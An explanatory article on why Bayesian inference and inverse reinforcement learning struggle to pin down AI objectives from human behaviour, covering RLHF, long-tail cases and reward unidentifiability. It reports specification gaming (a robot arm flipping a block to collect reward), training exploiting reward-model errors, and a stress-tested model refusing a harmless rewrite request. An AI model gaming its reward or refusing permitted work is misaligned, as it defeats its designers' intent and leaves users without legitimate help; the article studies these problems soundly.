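# The limits of Bayesian inference for specifying AI objectives from human values

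## What does it mean to infer an AI's objective from human values?

Value specification is the problem of giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system an objective that matches what people value. The objective is whatever designers build or train the system to bring about. In technical work, it is usually a reward function, a rule that assigns each state of the world or each action a number for how good it is. Designers can write this rule by hand or have the system infer it from what people do and say. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs based on evidence, provides a principled way to infer it. Researchers disagree about how far this approach could succeed, even if the inference were flawless.

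### From written objectives to learned ones

Hand-written objectives tend to leave out things their writers took for granted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm when the bottom face of the red block was high enough. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face, and collected the reward without stacking anything. A better rule would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but these conditions are easy to miss before the arm has flipped the block.

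Most tasks are harder to describe than stacking. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), give the example of driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how to trade one consideration off against another. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), attribute the difficulty partly to users, who often understand the objective only implicitly. They propose training a model of the reward from the user's feedback, then training an agent to score well on that model. They assume that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Ideal inference bears mainly on the first assumption, since it concerns the most a system could learn about intentions.

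### Bayes' rule and inverse reinforcement learning

Bayes' rule starts from a set of hypotheses. Each has a prior, which is its probability before the data, and a likelihood, which is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the data.

To apply Bayes' rule to values, one treats each candidate reward function as a hypothesis and each human action as data. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans stress that the reward function is a latent variable, meaning that it is part of the model but is never observed. The inference therefore needs a human model, an assumed link between what a person values and what the person does.

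Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) studies this problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward under a given reward function, whereas IRL infers the reward function from observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal and characterises every reward function that would make it so. A great many reward functions qualify, always including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. To choose among them, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that prefers a reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

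Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), gave up on choosing a single answer and computed a probability for every candidate. If R is a reward function and the data are pairs of a situation s and the action a that the person took in it, then

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The right-hand side is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of each action. Multiplying the likelihoods is valid only if the actions are independent of one another once R is fixed. Ramachandran and Amir get that independence by assuming that the person follows one unchanging policy (a rule for choosing actions). They also assume that the person is trying to maximise total reward and not, for instance, experimenting to see what happens.

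For the likelihood of a single action they use the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more probable:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / (the sum of the same expression over all available actions)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of the action, meaning the total reward the person can expect from taking it and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The number β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large the person almost always takes the best action. The model allows for mistakes, but only if those that lose more reward are rarer. It remains in wide use, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard model.

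A system may have to act before the posterior has settled on one reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prove that it minimises its expected loss by averaging the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and doing whatever is best under that average. Assistance games, in which an AI maximises a person's reward function without knowing it and learns about it from the person, build on the same kind of uncertainty. In experiments on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's method and produced better behaviour. The experts were simulated agents, neither of them quite optimal, and the experimenters could check the results against the true rewards, which nobody has for a human being.

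### A worked example

Suppose an AI watches Alice choose between tea and coffee on three mornings, and she takes tea every time. The AI considers two hypotheses: Alice values tea 1 unit more than coffee, or she values coffee 1 unit more than tea. It gives them equal prior probability, and β is 1.

If Alice prefers tea, the Boltzmann model gives her a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 73%, of choosing it on any given morning. If she prefers coffee, the probability of tea is about 27%. Each time she chooses tea, the AI multiplies its odds that she prefers tea by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e, or about 2.72. Three cups multiply the odds by e³, or about 20. If the AI starts from even odds, it ends up at about 20 to 1, or 95%, that she prefers tea.

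Very little of that 95% came from watching Alice. The data are the word "tea", three times over. Everything else is assumption, and changing the assumptions changes the answer:

- With β at 0.1, which makes Alice a nearly random chooser, the same three cups give only 57% for tea. With β at 3 they give odds of about 8,100 to 1.
- With β back at 1 and a prior of 9 to 1 in favour of coffee, they give 69%.
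- With a third hypothesis on the list, that Alice is indifferent, some of the probability would go there.

More mornings would fix part of this. After ten cups of tea in a row, the odds for tea reach about 2,400 to 1 even under the prior that favoured coffee. If the AI treated the strength of the preference as unknown, a long record of how often Alice chooses coffee instead of tea would also let it accurately estimate the product of β and the gap between the two drinks, but not either one separately. A 2-unit preference with β at 0.5 predicts exactly the same choices as a 1-unit preference with β at 1, so the AI can't distinguish how much Alice cares from how carefully she chooses, however long it watches.

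### Ideal inference

Real systems have limited data and make approximations, so when one fails, it is often hard to know whether those limits or the approach caused the failure. Ideal inference removes the limits by assuming exact Bayesian updating, unlimited computation and as much behavioural data as one likes. *What is ambitious value learning?* makes a very generous version of this assumption, in which researchers could place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of life so far, and record what the person does. The essay explicitly sets aside the problems of a system acting on its estimate before the estimate has converged, a reward function that stops being valid when circumstances change, and learning algorithms that get stuck on a poor solution.

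Assuming this much isolates the difficulties that more data and computing power cannot remove. As in the tea example, each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods. If two reward functions, each paired with a human model, assign the same probability to every action in every situation, that ratio is always 1, so no number of observations can change the prior odds. Paul Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" is a similar idealisation, in which the AI has complete knowledge of human behaviour and unlimited time to think.

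The idealisation can show that a plan is missing something, but not that the plan would work. An actual system will never have anything like as much data as ideal inference assumes, so a difficulty that disappears under ideal inference may still make the system fail.

### Two senses of misspecification

Unlimited computation does not correct a bad list of hypotheses, because Bayesian updating only shifts probability among the hypotheses it starts with. If the truth about people is not on the list, the model is misspecified. Suppose the coffee machine was broken on all three mornings and the AI's model of Alice leaves out that possibility. Alice would have drunk tea whatever she preferred, so the three cups are not evidence, and the probability that she prefers tea should still be 50%. The AI reports 95%, and after ten such mornings its odds are about 22,000 to 1. Steinhardt and Evans list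 this error among the standard pitfalls of IRL. If a system wrongly believes that a person could have taken some action, it may conclude that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. They describe similar errors that arise when a system is wrong about what a person knows or about a person's long-term plans.

Objective misspecification is a mismatch between the objective an AI received and what its designers wanted. The flipped Lego block is an example that involved no inference and no model of people. Objective misspecification is easy to confuse with a wrong human model because a wrong human model can cause it. If designers infer a reward function using a wrong human model and then give an AI that function to maximise, a mistake about Alice becomes a mistake in the AI's goal. But a wrong human model doesn't always lead to a wrong objective. A café that uses the same faulty inference only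 to decide how much tea to order will do well as long as the coffee machine stays broken.

### How current systems learn their objectives

Developers of large language models rely on three main sources for the objective: human preference ratings, written principles and automatically graded tasks.

The use of preference ratings, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), comes closest to the scheme above. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, lay out the usual steps. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry model:

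P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and β set to 1, so an answer that scores one unit higher is preferred 73% of the time, as tea was. The link is close enough that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats this whole stage of training as a form of IRL. Zeng and colleagues also note that the reward function that best fits the ratings is generally not unique unless one sets the reward of some reference answer in advance.

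RLHF departs from Bayes in the fitting step. Developers normally choose the single reward model that makes the ratings most probable, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) notes that this gives a point estimate with no measure of uncertainty. This matters for Alice because, if the size of her preference is free to vary, a bigger preference always makes three cups of tea more probable, so the best-fitting preference is infinitely large. A sensible prior would prevent that. The human model, Bradley-Terry, is also doubtful. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), it assumes that preferences depend only on differences in reward and that they are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C), but both assumptions fail in practice. Developers therefore routinely use a misspecified model.

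In the last step, developers train the language model to earn a high score from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty, training may exploit the reward model's errors. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, but the result is a distribution over answers, and the uncertainty about what people value has already been lost.

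*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes restoring uncertainty about rewards by giving each answer a distribution of possible rewards. The paper's results suggest that being more Bayesian is not automatically safer. Suppose an answer's reward is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1, and λ is 1. Ramachandran and Amir's rule would score the answer at its mean, 1. Hahami and colleagues' Bayesian derivation, which treats a high reward as a sign that the answer is optimal, scores it at 1.5, so uncertainty raises the score. To discourage the exploitation of errors, they recommend a pessimistic rule, derived by imagining an adversary who picks the reward. That rule scores the answer at 0.5.

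Developers usually apply written principles through reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) names alongside RLHF as a current method. A language model replaces the human rater. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, that model compares answers using a written list of principles. The reward model that developers fit to its judgments may have the same Bradley-Terry form as in RLHF. But the evidence about human values is now mostly the text of the principles and whatever the rating model learned about people in its own training. No step computes how probable that text would be under different hypotheses about what people value.

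With graded tasks, a program checks the result, such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is correct. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) writes this kind of training, too, as a generalised Bayesian posterior over outputs, with the exponential of the score in place of the likelihood. It calls this replacement a "pseudo-likelihood". The score is not the probability of anything a person did, so the resemblance to inferring values is purely formal. Someone decided what the tests should check, and that decision is a hand-written objective, like the reward for lifting the red block.

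## Why can't enough examples cover every case?

The mornings when Alice chose tea were all alike, so ten were enough to predict her choice on the eleventh. Most decisions that people might hand over to an AI vary much more. Situations that differ in many ways at once tend to form a long tail, which is a very large number of kinds of case that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Some are corner cases, where a rule that normally works gives the wrong answer, and collecting more examples is a slow way to find them.

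### How combinations produce a long tail

Suppose a situation has 20 features, such as the weather, the time of day and whether a child is present. Each feature takes its usual value 90% of the time, independently of the others. All 20 features take their usual values together only 12% of the time. There are 15,504 combinations with exactly five unusual features. Each comes up about twice in a million situations, but together they account for 3.2% of all situations. A set of 100,000 examples could still leave out most of these combinations.

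The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* makes a similar calculation for a driverless car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new sort of failure. It counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where a problem can occur, but this includes the same six subsystems many times over in different orders. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, still far more than engineers could check one by one. Because these failures have little in common, fixing one does not fix the others.

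The essay compares the engineers to a fire insurer that investigates every big fire and prevents similar ones. Fires of different sizes tend to have different causes, so preventing the once-a-year fires doesn't prevent the once-a-decade ones. In the essay's model, the rarest fires are so expensive that the insurer's expected loss is infinite. Readers objected that no insurer can owe more than the total of its policies. The author agreed, but replied that long tails usually cause harm through the combined frequency of many unrelated events, each with limited consequences.

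### The burning building and the smiley face

Anyone who writes an objective by hand has to think of the rare cases in advance. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with the Outcome Pump, a fictional device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. The user wants to get their elderly mother out of a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and specifies that the further she gets from the centre of the building, the better. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, which satisfies the specification because it moves her away from the centre.

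Suppose the user adds a rule against scattering the building over a wide area, and she then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The user wouldn't have thought to forbid either outcome, because no human rescuer would consider causing it. Specifying that she survives wouldn't be enough either, since the user also cares whether she is badly burned, whether the rescue traumatises her, and whether the family dog dies. With each exception, the wish comes closer to what Yudkowsky calls a "giant lookup table" of the user's judgments about every possible course of events. He thinks that a long but finite description could capture all of those judgments, and that no shorter wish is safe. In a note added in 2024, he stressed that the parable is about how much an objective has to contain, not about what a superintelligence could predict or understand.

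Yudkowsky's smiley-face thought experiment, which Richard Loosemore quotes at length in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, is meant to show that learning from examples may not remove the need for such a list. Programmers train a neural network on a million images, each labelled "happiness" or "not happiness", and build an AI that tries to bring about whatever the network classifies as happiness. The AI later becomes able to manufacture molecule-sized smiley faces. None appeared in the training images, but Yudkowsky argues that the simplest boundary around the images labelled "happiness" may well include them.

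Bill Hibbard, the other party to this debate, replied in 2006 that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Loosemore agrees, and adds that programmers could make the AI check its plans with them first. Both replies concern what a capable AI would understand and how its designers might use that understanding, but neither shows that the million labels ruled out the tiny faces.

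### How much a million examples leave out

A simple model gives a sense of the numbers. Rank the kinds of situation from the commonest to the rarest, and suppose that the k-th commonest has probability

p(k) = 0.61 / k²

The constant 0.61 (more exactly, 6/π²) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The most common kind makes up 61% of situations, and the ten most common make up 94%, so a system that has learned only those ten will look very competent.

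After n independent examples, the chance that kind k has not yet appeared is (1 − p(k))ⁿ. Multiplying this by p(k) and adding up over all kinds gives the expected share of future situations that are of a kind never seen:

unseen share = Σ p(k) × (1 − p(k))ⁿ ≈ 0.69 / √n

The square root comes from how slowly examples reach the rarer kinds. A kind is likely to have appeared once n × p(k) exceeds about 1, so n examples reach down to about rank √(0.61n), or rank 780 for a million examples. The kinds beyond rank K have a combined probability of about 0.61/K, so halving that probability requires going twice as far down the ranking, which takes four times as many examples.

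| Examples seen | Share of situations of an unseen kind | Out of 100 million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.69% | 690,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.069% | 69,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0069% | 6,900 |

A hundredfold increase in data cuts the share of decisions that are of unseen kinds only tenfold. Fixing problems as they come up helps somewhat. Without corrections, a system that starts with a million examples would make 69,000 of its next 100 million decisions on kinds it has never learned. If someone corrects the system the first time it meets each new kind, and it never needs correcting on that kind again, that number falls to about 12,500, one for each new kind.

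These figures depend heavily on the shape of the tail. If each kind were half as common as the one before it, a million examples would leave only about 140 unfamiliar decisions in 100 million. The 1/k² rule is an illustration, and real situations could have a thinner or fatter tail.

The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, measures the unseen share without assuming any particular shape:

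estimated unseen share = (number of kinds seen exactly once) / n

It works because an example taken out of the collection can stand in for a fresh one. Its kind is missing from the remaining examples exactly when that kind occurred only once, so the fraction of such examples estimates how often a fresh example will be of a new kind. Under the 1/k² rule, a million examples would contain about 1,380 kinds, of which about 690 would have occurred once, and 690 divided by a million is 0.069%, as before.

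The estimate applies only if we decide what counts as a kind and future situations come from the same source as the examples. An AI that changes the world can break the second condition, particularly if it optimises strongly and so seeks out corner cases. Before the AI could build molecular smiley faces, their frequency was zero, and no sample of photographs would have given any sign of them.

### What Bayes' rule does with unseen cases

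Suppose a Bayesian system considers two hypotheses about the labelled images. On one, "happiness" means a smiling person. On the other, it means any smiling face, whatever its size and whatever it is made of. All the smiling faces in the million images belong to people, so the two hypotheses assign the same probability, say 99%, to every correct label. Then

P(person | data) / P(face | data) = P(person) / P(face) × (0.99 / 0.99)^1,000,000 = P(person) / P(face)

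If the system started at 4 to 1 in favour of "person", it is still at 4 to 1 after a million images, while a hypothesis that confidently mislabels just 100 of the images falls behind by a factor of roughly 10²⁰⁰. The system ends up almost certain about every ordinary photograph but only 80% confident that a molecular smiley face isn't happy, because the prior alone determines its answer in that case.

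A common prior favours simplicity by halving a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit (binary digit) needed to describe it. If it takes ten extra bits to say that the face must belong to a living person, the correct hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 1,024 and stays there. This is a Bayesian version of Yudkowsky's worry about the simplest boundary. The correct hypothesis need not be longer, though, because a system that has already learned from other data what a person is may be able to describe "smiling person" as briefly as "smiling face".

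Ideal inference would avoid this difficulty. If researchers could put someone in any simulated situation, they could ask about the tiny smiley face directly, and a single clear answer would multiply the odds by 99. Unlimited data of this kind would reduce the unseen share to zero, but with any finite budget, someone has to think of the question before it can be asked.

### Do learned concepts carry over to new cases?

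The arithmetic above assumes that the system knows nothing about a kind of case it hasn't seen, but people usually know something. A driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still knows to avoid it. In the discussion of *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, one participant pointed out that human drivers have fallback rules such as "don't hit things", which work even when they can't tell what the thing is. A single rule this broad covers many unusual cases.

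Another participant argued that an AI able to cause an existential catastrophe would have to be very good at generalising, because it would have no earlier catastrophe to learn from. The participant concluded that such an AI should handle rare cases well too. But its abilities might generalise better than its understanding of the goals people want it to pursue. The essay's author thought there was a strong chance that good general prediction would be enough in practice, but knew of no model for predicting when it would fail.

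In Bayesian terms, this reply is a claim that systems that have learned from broad data have a prior favouring the answers people would give, even in cases the examples don't cover. If that holds for 99% of the 69,000 unfamiliar decisions, about 690 will still be mistakes. How often it holds has to be measured, and driverless cars are one possible source of evidence.

Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody behind the wheel through city traffic, which constantly produces new combinations of circumstances. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with human driving across eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where a driver has to respond to many other people at once.

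The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, followed with an independent study in July 2026. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities.

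That is good evidence against the strong version of the long-tail argument, which says that fixing problems one by one could never produce a car safer than a human driver. Waymo's engineers did not need to have seen every combination. But the reduction varied by city. Collision Repair Mag reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but a rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin. The Austin figure means very little, because at the four-city human rate, people would have had only about two crashes in the 555,000 miles Waymo drove there. The study also left out freeways, where Waymo was not yet operating, and it could calculate rates only for Waymo because no other company had published enough mileage.

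Automated vehicles may do much worse in some conditions than in others. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched accidents by their circumstances. Automated vehicles had fewer accidents than human drivers in most circumstances, but 5.25 times as many at dawn or dusk. Those data mixed driverless cars with cars that only assist a human driver, so they don't show that Waymo has this weakness. Jang's own analysis, limited to driverless operation, found that single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of the total than they do for human drivers. If the cars often misread strange scenes and drove into things, we might expect that share to be larger than for human drivers.

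Driving is also a rather easy test of value specification. Almost everyone agrees that crashes are bad, so the cars mainly had to generalise about how to avoid them. Conflicts between values are a harder test because the system has to generalise about what people want.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated a large number of such conflicts for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. A model specification, or spec, is a document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. The researchers took 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two values in a pair. They also wrote versions of each request in which the user clearly favours one of the values. This gave more than 410,000 scenarios, of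 which they analysed about 300,000.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request, and another model rated how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios (about 73%), and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000 (about 23%).

Models from different companies can disagree because they were trained differently, without any of them being in error. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own published spec, using three models as judges and counting an ambiguous verdict as a failure. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models tested. All five passed in 76.1% of a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, but in only 17.9% of the scenarios where they disagreed strongly with one another. All five failed in 1.1% of the random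 sample and 5.1% of the high-disagreement scenarios.

Some of these failures came from conflicting or unclear principles in the spec, not from the models. In one case, a model refused a request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang and emojis. One judge accepted the refusal because the spec allows a model to push back when a request goes against the user's interests. Another called it a violation because the spec also lets users have their own text transformed. Probably no one would have written a rule for this case in advance, and the two rules that do apply conflict.

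The researchers designed these scenarios to be difficult, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use, and developers have since replaced the models. The failure rates are also rough, because the three judges agreed only moderately. Even so, a 76% pass rate on conflicts that nobody wrote rules for shows a good deal of generalisation. The models' disagreements show that it was incomplete, and that systems which behave alike on ordinary requests can differ on unusual ones, as the two hypotheses about smiling faces did.

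### Average performance and guarantees

Suppose a system has a 99% chance of giving the right answer for each kind of case it hasn't seen, and 1,000 such kinds matter. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 1,000 right is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000, so it is almost certain to get at least one wrong despite its high average accuracy. To have even a 50% chance of getting them all right, it would need about a 99.93% chance of being right on each.

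Testing has a similar limit. If a particular failure never occurs in 50 million miles of driving, it could still happen as often as once every 17 million miles, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion miles would take about three billion miles without a failure.

For driverless cars, average performance is mostly what matters. Human drivers also fail in unusual situations, and engineers can fix the software after a crash before another happens. Much commercial software is very valuable despite being full of bugs, for the same reason. Average performance is less reassuring when a single mistake could be very large or impossible to undo, because the expected harm then depends on rare cases that barely affect the average.

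Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that designers want an image classifier that classifies any image correctly, but they train it to make as few mistakes as possible on a given set of images. Rudner and Toner also looked at learning from human feedback and at inverse reward design, in which a system treats its written objective as evidence about what the designers wanted. They concluded that neither method is guaranteed to prevent specification problems, and they called for algorithms with provable limits on how badly a system can do in the worst case.

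## Would complete knowledge of human behaviour reveal what people want?

An AI that knew what a person would do in every situation would still have to work out what the person wants. Christiano isolates this step in his "easy goal inference problem", in which an AI has unlimited computation and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. The table includes everything the person would say, so the AI can look up the person's answer to any question. Christiano thinks the problem is wide open, and very hard even when the person is making simple decisions in a toy universe.

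### Why prediction is not enough

Suppose Alice resolves every morning to skip cake, then buys a slice whenever she passes the café counter. An AI that perfectly copied what she does in every situation would make the same resolutions and buy the same cake. Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of her behaviour only lets the AI imitate her. To serve Alice better than she serves herself, the AI also needs a model of her mistakes, so that it can decide which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard.

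The AI can't choose that model by its accuracy, because conflicting accounts of what Alice wants can predict everything she does and says. Perhaps she wants to skip the cake and gives in to temptation, or perhaps she wants the cake and doesn't mean her resolutions. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from rationality would be any easier than describing human behaviour in full. The error models in use are much simpler, and mostly add random noise to otherwise sensible choices.

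Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another. The largest published use of IRL is in this domain. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. Christiano expects the approach to fail for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread far beyond one simple domain.

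### Different rewards that fit the same behaviour

Even if an AI knows exactly how a person turns wants into actions, the person's behaviour does not fully reveal what they want. The simplest example is a reward of zero everywhere, which, as Ng and Russell noted, makes all behaviour optimal. But under a zero reward, the Boltzmann model predicts that Alice chooses tea half the time, so if she chooses it 73% of the time, an AI using that model can rule out a zero reward.

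Potential shaping is a subtler change. Give every state a number Φ, called its potential, and add this amount to the reward for each move from state s to state s′:

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9, the park near Alice's house has a potential of 10, and everywhere else has a potential of 0. Alice now gains 9 for entering the park and loses 10 for leaving it. If she leaves on the next step, the loss is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. If she stays forever, she loses 1 on every step, and those losses also add up to 9 after discounting. Every route from her house has the same total value as before, so her choices stay the same, including her mistakes under the Boltzmann model. The AI can't tell whether she loves arriving in the park and hates leaving it, or doesn't care about the park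 at all.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that fits a given policy in a given environment. Their person follows a version of the Boltzmann model, and the AI knows the person's policy exactly. The rewards that fit are

f(s, a) = λ × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the states that a may lead to)

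where π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, λ measures how random the person's choices are (it corresponds to 1/β), and v is any function that gives each state a number. Each choice of v gives a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly. If there are 1,000 states with 4 actions in each, a reward function consists of 4,000 numbers. The policy supplies only 3,000 of them, since the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and the other 1,000 are free.

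As long as nothing changes, this does no harm, because the same behaviour is best under all of these rewards. But suppose the AI has recorded the 9 units as a reward for taking the north path out of Alice's house, which leads to the park. The council then reroutes the path straight to the café. The AI now expects Alice to collect 9 units on the path without losing 10 for leaving the park, so it sends her that way every time.

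*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extended the analysis to rewards that also depend on where an action leads. It covered three common models of human behaviour: perfect optimisation, the Boltzmann model and the close variant that Cao and colleagues used. Some ambiguity about the reward remained under all three, and Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will fully remove it outside very narrow domains.

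### What several environments can add

The AI can also learn from changes like the new path. If Alice's choices after the rerouting don't reflect an extra 9 units, the AI can reject the reward that predicted them. A second person with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5 would be just as informative. For that person, losing 10 on the next step counts for only 5, so a quick visit to the park would be worth a net 4 units. The AI could check whether the person goes out of their way to visit.

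Cao and colleagues proved that knowing an agent's policies in two environments, or under two discount factors, can determine its whole reward function except for a constant added everywhere, which affects no choice. The two cases must differ enough in how actions lead to later states. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, comparing the two policies gives 4,000 equations for 2,000 unknowns, so there is usually more than enough information.

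Other results support this. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers a learner that can choose which environments to watch someone in. The number of environments it needs grows at most logarithmically with the number of states. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which two or three experts are enough.

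Ideal inference would easily supply the extra environments, but the theorem of Cao and colleagues also needs several assumptions that more data would not supply:

- Alice has the same reward function in every environment, or the two people have the same one.
- She chooses exactly as the model says, and the AI already knows how random her choices are.
- The AI knows her discount factor, and she discounts at a constant rate.

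With real data, the two environments must also differ substantially, or small errors in the measured policies become large errors in the inferred reward.

Recent work has not removed the underlying ambiguity. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies people who respond to one another's strategies. An AI that sees only one fixed pair of strategies may be unable to recover the exact reward. The paper therefore aims for a reward that leads to roughly the same best responses, but it finds that one fixed pair may not be enough even for that. Rawat and Rust's survey of economics and machine learning lists the ambiguity of rewards among the basic challenges both fields still share. Both fields also assume that people are rational, in the sense that they maximise expected reward given their beliefs.

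### Armstrong and Mindermann's planner-reward pairs

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of rationality. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. All of the person's skill, biases and mistakes belong to the planner. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) is exactly the policy the person follows. As in Christiano's problem, the AI already knows that policy, so it can predict the person perfectly.

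Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the person's actual policy. In Alice's case, all of these pairs predict the same resolutions and the same cake:

| How Alice plans | What she wants | What an AI serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibly, except that she gives in to temptation | To skip the cake | Keep cake out of her sight |
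| The exact reverse of that planner | The exact reverse, so to eat the cake | Put cake in front of her |
| She acts the same way whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything at all |
| She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she already does | Keep her habits as they are |
| She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To do anything except what she does | Steer her away from all her habits |

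The second row fits the same behaviour because the two reversals cancel. The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so −p(−R) = p(R). Asking Alice what she wants doesn't help, because her answers are part of the policy that both accounts explain. On the reversed account, she systematically says the opposite of what would get her what she wants.

Observing Alice in more environments doesn't help either. It helped in Cao and colleagues' work because the AI knew how Alice would plan in each environment, but an unknown planner could plan differently in every one. All five pairs give probability 1 to everything Alice does, so a Bayesian system can only use its prior to choose between them.

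Choosing the wrong pair can make an AI perform very badly. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an AI does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible shortfall. For example, suppose the AI's options score from 0 to 10 under a reward function R, and it picks one that scores 7, which is 3 short of the best. Under −R, the best option scores 0 and the AI's choice scores −7, which is 7 short. The two shortfalls add up to 10 whichever option the AI picks, so one of them must be at least 5.

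### Does a preference for simplicity help?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They argue that the pairs in the last three rows of the table are all close to the minimum complexity, whatever the person is like.

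Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Anyone who has the policy can also build the last three pairs from it with a few extra lines of code. For example, suppose the shortest program for Alice's policy is 1,000,000 bits long, and that it takes 100 bits of code to run a planner on a reward and 100 bits to build any of the last three pairs from the policy. Then every compatible pair is at least 999,900 bits long, and the last three are at most 1,000,100 bits long, which puts them within 200 bits of the simplest compatible pair.

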